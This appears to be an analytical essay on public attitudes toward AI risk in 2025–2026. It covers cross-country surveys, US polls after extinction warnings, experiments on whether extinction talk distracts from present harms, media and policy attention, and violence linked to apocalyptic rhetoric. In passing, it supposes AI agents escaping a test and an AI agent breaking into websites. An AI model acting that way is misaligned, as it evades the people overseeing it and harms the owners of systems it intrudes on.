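US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, Yeni Şafak reports. In November he added that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump had used the word "hoax" when the heads of American AI companies asked for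 coordination in September, but Bessent was now discussing several of the same risks with Beijing.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before the channel could work, each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing them. He thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected officials to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most the two countries could achieve as rivals, because China believes it can still catch up.

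Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese committee had used almost the same words in 2021. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said on the day of the meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, whereas Beijing wants the United Nations to take the leading role.

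Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving "SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported his account alongside that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which referred to "AI" and didn't mention the military. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that TC260 counts as an AI safety risk.

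## Public worry about AI in different countries

American and Chinese officials can discuss the same dangers, but in international surveys Americans are among the most worried about AI and people in China are among the most excited. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in everyday life, and outside the United States they rarely ask about human extinction.

### Who asked, and what they asked

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Axios says the interviews were by phone, though Pew has usually interviewed people in poorer countries face to face. Respondents said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned,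 or equally both.

The market research company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, mostly online. For the 2025 edition, it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". In the newest edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, almost as many people were excited as nervous, and people in Asia and Latin America were again more positive than average.

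The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the largest of the three studies, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It defined trust as being willing to rely on AI output or share information with AI. Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen topic: chatbots and similar tools, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general.

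Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data, reproduces results from all three, so its agreement with them is not additional evidence.

Online panels miss people who are rarely or never online. The Melbourne researchers matched their samples to official figures for age, gender and region, but 51% of respondents had a university education. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. In about half of Pew's countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned, so online surveys probably make some poorer countries look more hopeful than they are. The gap between richer and poorer countries remained when the Melbourne team controlled for age and education, but such adjustments cannot recover the views of people the panel never reached.

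### Where people worry most

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Concern and excitement about AI* that, across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The mainly excited group was not the largest in any country. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

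Ipsos also found a mix of optimism and worry in 2025, with 59% of respondents saying AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% saying the products made them nervous. In the Melbourne study, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

The table combines the three studies. "Mainly concerned" is Pew's category, and the second column counts people who use AI tools at least every few months.

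| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Use AI tools (Melbourne) | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 53% | About half mainly concerned; 67% expect AI to eliminate jobs |
| Britain | 39% | 52% | 47% of women and 32% of men mainly concerned |
| Canada | 40% | 50% | 68% expect AI to eliminate jobs |
| Australia | 46% | 50% | About half mainly concerned |
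| Italy | 50% | 60% | About half mainly concerned |
| Brazil | 48% | 82% | About half mainly concerned |
| Japan | 32% | 50% | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates |
| South Korea | 46% | 61% | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates |
| India | 65% | 92% | The same view of jobs, but nervousness rose 14 points in a year |
| Singapore | 81% | 73% | Over 80% expect AI to change their lives profoundly within five years |
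| Indonesia | 76% | Not surveyed | Among the most excited countries, with under half nervous |

English-speaking countries stand out for their worry about AI. Only 30% of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of the 47 countries surveyed, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. But Italians, Greeks and Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans, so the contrast is not simply between the English-speaking world and Asia.

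### Why countries differ

In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that AI offers people in emerging economies more, relative to what they already have, and that this encourages them to trust it. Consistent with this, half the people in those economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, against 38% in advanced economies. But Singapore is rich and hopeful about AI. In Brazil, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, which is too fast for a change in national income to explain.

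Trust in government has better evidence behind it. In the Melbourne team's statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in the laws and institutions around it. The Ipsos figures in the table fit this, with Singapore and Indonesia at one end and the United States at the other. Japan is an exception, because its people trust their government on AI about as little as Americans do, yet most expect AI to create jobs.

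These are correlations, as the researchers say, and people who already like AI may be readier to trust whoever regulates it. The pattern could also arise if people in some countries tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, including that AI is beneficial and that their government can handle it. Even within one country, the figure depends on the question. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew, asking at about the same time whether it would do so "effectively", got 44%.

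Differences in experience with AI might explain why worry varies between countries. In emerging economies, 80% of people use AI tools regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. Within countries, too, people who are more familiar with AI are often more enthusiastic about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

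But enthusiasts are also more likely to seek out AI and read about it, and greater use hasn't always brought more trust. When the Melbourne team repeated some questions from a 2022 survey of 17 countries, employees' use of AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI had fallen in most of the countries. Awareness of AI doesn't fit the differences between countries either. It was higher in Japan, Germany, France and the United States than in India and Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI*.

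Some people blame the media, and they may be partly right, but none of these studies measured what respondents read or watched. Concern in Italy, Greece and Brazil is also hard to attribute to English-language newspapers. The media explanation is a guess until someone compares how much each country's news coverage focused on AI's dangers with yearly changes in that country's survey answers.

### Extinction, jobs and everyday harms

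In the Melbourne study, 79% of people were concerned about harm from AI, and 43% said they had experienced or seen it. The most common worries included the loss of human contact, cybersecurity, lost privacy, false information and lost jobs. Fewer people, about a third in each case, worried about unfair treatment caused by bias or about the environment. Bias is a central concern of the AI ethics field, so the public's order of worries differs from that field's as well as from the AI safety field's. The worries were similar across countries, but extinction was not on the list, so these surveys don't measure how Indians or Italians would rank it.

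In a survey in early 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 79% about its effect on children's development. Only 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov didn't specify AI, so the 41% would include anyone who feared only nuclear weapons.

More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about their own. In 2024 Pew found that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5% expected more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, and 41% of those with jobs were worried about losing work or hours to AI. Personal worry looks weaker still outside the United States. Across the 30 countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 11% thought it very likely that AI would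 replace their job within five years, and 56% thought it unlikely.

Fear of extinction can be common without affecting how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to them, because a voter who can name only two issues may put the rent and a sick parent's health cover first and still be frightened of AI.

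In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October 2026, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). "Human control" is easy to approve of, and it can mean restraining a runaway superintelligence or having a clerk check a computer's decision before somebody loses a pension. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the AI safety field's main concern now matches jobs among the public's worries.

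### One fear, several percentages

In September 2026, Politico published a poll about whether AI would destroy humanity. The London research firm Public First (not the American super PAC of the same name) surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

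In one survey question, 17% of Americans said they expect AI to destroy humanity, 37% saw at least a significant risk of this, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) used the largest and described it as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", although only 26% had picked that answer.

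Two weeks later the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, 10 points above Politico's widest figure. Two samples of 1,000 would seldom differ by more than about 4 points by chance, so the polls probably differed in some other way.

The difference in wording could account for the whole 10-point gap. If both samples held the same opinions, and the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk would all have said they were concerned, then Quinnipiac's other 10 points must come from the remaining 37%. About 27% of the people who didn't see at least a moderate risk would therefore need to be concerned. This is quite plausible, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent can think a house fire unlikely and still worry about one.

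Wording may not explain the whole difference between the two polls. OpenAI shelved a model over safety fears just before Quinnipiac published its results, and the two organisations may have reached different kinds of people. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask each question of a random half of the same sample. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with the 41% who had worried about "a technology" months earlier would be more misleading, because it would suggest that fear had almost doubled even though the question had also changed.

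### American opinion before and after September

The table shows American results by party, except that Politico's figures are for people who voted for Harris or Trump in the 2024 presidential election.

| Survey date | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | Worried about losing work to AI (Annenberg, workers only) | 41% | 50% | 32% |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% | 46% | 37% |
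| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 63% | 72% | 61% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Should pause AI development (Politico) | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Published 8 October 2026 | AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |

Public opinion of AI was worsening well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) reported by early September that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen in a year from 31% to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. These are the best American trends available because the pollsters repeated their own questions, and the September warnings can't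 have caused them.

Politico's poll came a few days after Coxon's post and Dario Amodei's essay. It found that 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty of extinction. The nearest earlier figure is from June, when 27% of voters thought extinction likely. But "likely" and "significant risk" mean different things, and Jain's sample included only registered voters. Without the same question from the summer, nobody can tell how much of the 10-point difference was real, or whether a real rise came from Coxon's and Amodei's warnings or from the July break-in at Hugging Face.

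The government's attack on effective altruism can hardly have affected Politico's respondents, because the Pentagon's first post appeared around the day the poll closed. In the AP-NORC poll, which came out after the attack, most people still thought AI was moving too fast, including about half of Republicans, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Attacking the people who issued the warnings evidently hadn't ended the worry, though it may have reduced it among Republicans.

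Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether AI will cause extinction than on what to do about AI. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. On the speed of AI development, where Trump had taken a public position, the gap was about 25 points. Part of that gap may be a response to him, but the parties were already far apart on who should control AI. When YouGov (2026) asked in March 2026 about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Democrats backed companies' right to limit military use of their AI by 64% to 10%, while Republicans backed the military by 47% to 24%.

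Party used to matter less on broader questions about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", with results much like those of its 2022 report. The separate polls in the table can't distinguish the effects of the incident, the warnings and the attack. Asking members of both parties the same question in June, late July, and early and late September 2026 could have done so.

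### Fear without the movement

Half of Americans were already mainly concerned about AI in the spring of 2025, well before the press began explaining effective altruism to general readers in the autumn of 2026. So most of this worry didn't depend on people joining the movement, agreeing with it, or even knowing its name. Officials who blame effective altruists for public alarm would have to explain why concern is just as common in Greece and Brazil. Discrediting the movement also wouldn't give workers a reason to stop worrying about losing their jobs.

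The movement may still have influenced people who had never heard of it. The 2023 extinction statement was on front pages around the world, and a voter could remember the warning but forget who organised it. This could explain part of Jain's 27%, but it is a much weaker explanation for worry about jobs or privacy. Pollsters could test it by asking people who think extinction is likely when they first thought so and why.

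Gebru and Torres's claim is about the people who build and fund AI, so public fear that began without effective altruism doesn't refute it. That fear doesn't confirm that AI is dangerous either, because most respondents have no special knowledge of AI and many have heard the same few stories. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the 1984 film *Terminator*, but his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night.

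## Experiments on whether talk of extinction changes public priorities

Polls show that many people worry about extinction and about their jobs, but not whether one worry reduces the other. Critics of the 2023 extinction warnings say it does. Their distraction claim is about cause and effect, and it could apply at three levels:

- Members of the public who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, false information or lost jobs.
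- Editors and reporters who cover extinction publish fewer stories about present harms.
- Governments and funders who take extinction seriously spend less money, staff time and legislative effort on present harms.

Talk of extinction could distract policymakers from present harms even if it does not distract the public, and a survey of the public would not detect this. Newspaper readers might stay as angry as ever about a faulty benefits algorithm while the minister who could fix it spends the month preparing a summit on rogue AI.

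### What Hoes and Gilardi found

The most direct test of the claim about the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them in advance so that they could not pick the most convenient ones afterwards.

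Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, on AI as a threat to human existence, on immediate harms such as bias, or on AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' stories would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

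Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale; +0.31 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |
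| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale and +0.14 on a 10-point scale (neither significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (not significant) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (borderline) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |

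If extinction stories distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would all be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller.

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false alarms on average even if the headlines had no effect. After correction, the May result had a p-value of 0.051, so close to 0.05 that the threshold alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

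The better reason to doubt the May result is that the June experiment did not reproduce it. The published p-value implies that the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Unlike the June experiment, the May one included Britons and asked each participant to rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might matter, or the May result might be chance. The phrase "do not distract" in the title is therefore a little stronger than the results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as giving no consistent evidence of distraction.

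Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. Some people may have let their doubts about extinction affect their ratings, even though the question told them to assume that it happened.

### What five headlines cannot show

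Distraction involves a choice between dangers, but a rating scale lets someone give both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked some participants to sign a petition, but they tested the distraction claim on ratings. A stricter test would give people an imaginary budget of 100 points to divide among dangers and see whether extinction stories led them to give fewer points to present harms.

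The experiments also gave participants stories about extinction without taking other stories away, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave off something else, such as an article on biased hiring software. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any alarming news about AI. That could explain why the extinction headlines raised ratings of immediate harm in February.

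Participants answered straight after reading five headlines, and the effect might fade by the next morning. Reading a hundred over a year might have a much larger effect. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through the open letters, the Bletchley summit and months of coverage, so any change in priorities that talk of extinction had already caused would have affected them too.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were not the editors, ministers or grant-makers whose attention most concerns the critics.

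Despite these limits, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments and says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In economics, two goods are complements if buying more of one leads people to want more of the other, and substitutes if it leads them to want less. The February results fit the idea that readers' worries about AI are complements, but they don't show whether a parliamentary committee can deal with several of those worries at once.

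### Newer tests of messages

Since 2025, researchers have mostly studied which messages move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between a story about extinction and their own lives. The researchers work for communications and policy groups that want the public to put pressure on governments, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages fail.

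If extinction stories barely change people's priorities, they can't be distracting people much. That fits Jain's poll, in which far more voters thought extinction likely than put AI among their main concerns.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026), messages that began with current problems worked, but the firm's first attempt to make people worry about catastrophe, which relied on warnings that others had issued, fell short. Participants supported six policies, including compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can win support for controls on advanced AI without persuading anyone that humanity might end, although focus groups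 are small and have no control group, so they can't measure how people reason.

Researchers have also begun to vary the tone and language of warnings. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read either nothing or one of three articles about AI's threat to humanity, each with a different emotional appeal, to test whether fear or hope does more to raise concern and build support for regulation. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on the 2023 complaint by Gebru and her co-authors that talk of machine minds misleads people. Participants answered questions, read a packet of articles that described AI either in human terms or not, and answered again. One group instead read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session can shift opinions at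 all. Without this check, a finding of no effect might only mean that the reading was too short.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a discussion of AI and human extinction at Harvard on 11 March 2026, taken before and after the event. The audience heard structured arguments rather than headlines, which is closer to how somemight form a considered view. But people who attend such an event are unusually interested in the subject, and without a comparison group, the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The researchers asked how much priority extinction risk should get, but to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, they would also have needed to ask about those harms.

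### Do labels discredit a warning?

When the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026, it assumed that a label can make people discount a warning. Opinion researchers have come close to testing this assumption.

In three pilot studies, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they liked effective altruism's terms and causes. Among about 1,200 British adults, "AI safety" was one of the best-liked ideas, and "effective altruism" scored only slightly lower. Longtermism was much less popular. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose "effective giving", the second least popular item, over longtermism.

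Another of the studies, with about 1,400 American adults, described the same causes in either milder or more controversial words. For AI, half the participants read about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the other half read about threats from AI that could cause human extinction. The controversial wording was generally less popular across the causes. But it made no apparent difference for pandemics, even though it mentioned the possible destruction of humanity, which suggests that mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. The researchers warn that the samples were too small to detect any but fairly large differences.

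People's approval of a term that a pollster explains politely doesn't show how they would react to it as an insult. None of these studies tests whether people believe a warning less when the person giving it is called a "doomer" or an "effective altruist". Research on claims about AI's environmental impact has found that people respond about the same whether a scientist or a journalist makes them, but neither "scientist" nor "journalist" is a hostile label.

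A cheap experiment could show every participant the same paragraph about AI agents escaping a test, attributed at random to "an AI researcher", "an effective altruist", "an AI doomer" or "a former employee who resigned". Participants would then say whether they think the danger is real, the speaker is honest, and the government should act. If the labels lowered trust in the speaker but not belief in the danger, the Pentagon's posts would have hurt the movement without reassuring the public.

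### What newspapers and posts contain

The press could stop covering AI's present harms even if readers still cared about them. Testing that requires counting what journalists publish, and the largest recent count comes from Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They collected 371,312 articles published in English-language newspapers around the world between January 2018 and June 2024, and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

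Their method represents every word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. An algorithm then finds the groups of words that make up the texts, and the researchers read typical examples and name each group. One group of Twitter words, which they named "Existential Risk", included "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". They found groups about bias in both the newspapers and the tweets. Other groups were about job replacement, misinformation, surveillance, robot vacuum cleaners and the Hollywood strike.

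The list shows that public discussion of AI covers many topics besides extinction and bias. A newspaper that ran more stories about extinction could therefore have cut its coverage of smart speakers rather than its stories about bias.

Automatic sorting can put different topics in the same group. In the newspapers, the group that the researchers named "X-risk campaigns" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) included both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Campaigners against killer robots often mean weapons that armies are already developing. Anyone using that group to measure extinction coverage would count some stories about a much nearer danger, and would need to check a sample by hand.

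Anthis and colleagues measured how common topics were over time, but they state that they did not measure how the framing of AI affects its development. If one topic rose while another fell, that wouldn't prove that one displaced the other, since events also change the news. A stronger test would compare newspapers that covered the May 2023 extinction statement heavily with similar ones that gave it little coverage, and see whether the first group published fewer stories about present harms over the following months than the second.

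Other counts of news coverage give different results. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hopes for healthcare. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarming coverage often follows existential themes. Neither finding shows that one kind of story crowded out another.

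*Why They Disagree* catalogues arguments from podcast guests. Only one speaker said that speculation about an AI uprising obscures present harm, while six made nearly the opposite complaint, that complacency and denial delay work on safety. The first complaint may be more common elsewhere, because long interviews about the future of AI probably attract guests who like big questions. Both complaints are about misdirected attention and need the same kind of evidence.

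Anthis and colleagues suggest another way warnings might backfire. People simplify what they hear, so "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can turn into "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings were critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If this happens often, the main side effect of extinction talk is a faster AI race, which would also worsen present harms.

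### Governments and funders

Critics worry most about institutions. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harm AI already does and the speculative risks that dominate prominent governance efforts, such as the Bletchley summit. They argue that the emphasis on catastrophe draws attention away from pressing social and ethical problems. Bletchley's agenda was mostly about frontier models, which fits their description. But the gap shows only that the two subjects got unequal attention, and governments might have neglected bias just as much if nobody had mentioned extinction.

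*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords didn't rule out catastrophe, however. The article argues that even this focus on immediate dangers misses much of what AI means for the global South, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. It adds that rich countries' attention to existential risk drives investment whose burdens fall on poorer countries.

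In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from critics' articles and interviews. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects and therefore distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect of extinction talk | What Swoboda and colleagues concluded |
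|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and some of the money could go to reducing present harms |
| Executives dominate the policy debate | They are prominent, but their wealth and power explain that, and industries such as tobacco usually play down risks |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | The evidence is limited, and firms react quickly to current embarrassments, as Google did when its image generator produced biased pictures |
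| Politicians legislate for future AI | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed bills on deepfakes, and Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs |

They concluded that the claims are "largely unsupported", but allowed that there may be some distraction because priorities can conflict. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator who worried mainly about catastrophe might not bother.

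One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so he has a stake in the conclusion. The argument doesn't depend on him, though. Its main weakness is that its evidence is a set of examples, mostly from California and Washington, and a critic can find counterexamples. Britain removed bias from its AI institute's remit, for instance, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring systems. Both decisions had other causes, so neither proves distraction, but they show why a few well-chosen laws can't settle the question.

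The reconstruction is also stricter than critics need. It combines four effects, but a critic could drop three and argue only that officials have limited time. That version is simple and plausible, and evidence about hype or investment is irrelevant to it.

Records of how institutions spend their time and money would help show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on present harms, and that after an extinction scare it spends 30 hours, 12 of them on present harms. Critics would call this a distraction because the share spent on present harms fell from 80% to 40%, while defenders would call it a benefit because the hours rose by half. Both would need to compare the 12 hours with the time the committee would have spent on present harms without the scare. If similar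 committees in countries where the scare got little coverage went from 8 hours on present harms to 16, the scare probably reduced the committee's time on present harms by about 4 hours. If they stayed at 8, it probably added 4.

Researchers could assemble most of this from public records:

- Research councils publish their grants, so coders could sort them into work on catastrophic risk, work on present harms, and both.
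- American state legislatures publish every bill, and the 50 states provide a natural comparison, because some took up catastrophic risk years before others.
- Committees publish transcripts and witness lists, which show who got to speak and for how long.
- Regulators publish staff numbers and enforcement cases, which would show whether officials left one kind of work for the other.

A private grant to an AI safety laboratory, such as one from Dustin Moskovitz, takes money from AI ethics only if the donor would otherwise have funded ethics research. If the money would otherwise have gone to global health, the loss falls on work such as malaria research. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding as concern about extinction grew. That counts against a large diversion of money, but it doesn't show how much more those organisations might otherwise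 have received.

### Does apocalyptic talk lead to violence?

Another alleged effect of extinction talk is violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and feel less bound by ordinary ethics. She compares the fear of AI with the apocalyptic ideas of the Islamic State, white supremacists and Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial society was a disaster. She also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths. Their leader came out of the rationalist community, though Abrams notes that the leader does not represent that community as a whole. She adds that much of the frightening language comes from the heads of AI companies.

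Her main recent example is the attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. At about 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to prosecutors, the same man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco* adds that the document named technology leaders and advocated violence.

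If the allegations are true, belief in extinction explains why the attacker chose Altman but not why he turned to violence, since many people hold such beliefs and almost none of them attack anyone. Jain's poll implies that tens of millions of American voters think AI is likely to cause extinction, and Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Apocalyptic talk might still slightly raise the risk of violence across a very large audience, but one attack is too little evidence to tell.

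The man's history doesn't show whether the warnings pushed him towards violence or whether he was drawn to them because he was already in trouble. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, and the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* noted that nobody knew what had turned him from online argument to violence. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking in June for a woman who might have helped him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health came out at a court hearing in July.

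Incidents are also hard to count. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, which doesn't suggest a political motive, though the shooting had looked like a second attack.

Even a careful count of attacks would take years to show a pattern. If attacks on AI companies happened once a year on average, chance alone would produce two or more in about one year in four, so two attacks in the year after a prominent warning would be weak evidence that the warning caused them. Threats are far more common than attacks, so researchers could learn more from monthly records of threats against technology executives, sorted by motive. If threats that mentioned extinction rose after each wave of warnings while threats about jobs or data centres did not, Abrams's case would be much stronger. Researchers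 could also compare the few forum members who made threats with the many who read the same messages and never did.

Abrams wants companies to be open about the dangers, with warnings based on facts and without "doomerism". That is good advice against exaggeration, but it doesn't help a speaker who honestly believes the danger is extreme. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, a calmer tone wouldn't have made the number less frightening. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that fear about AI "is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the violence and kept warning about extinction. These positions are consistent, since condemning an attack doesn't require giving up a forecast.
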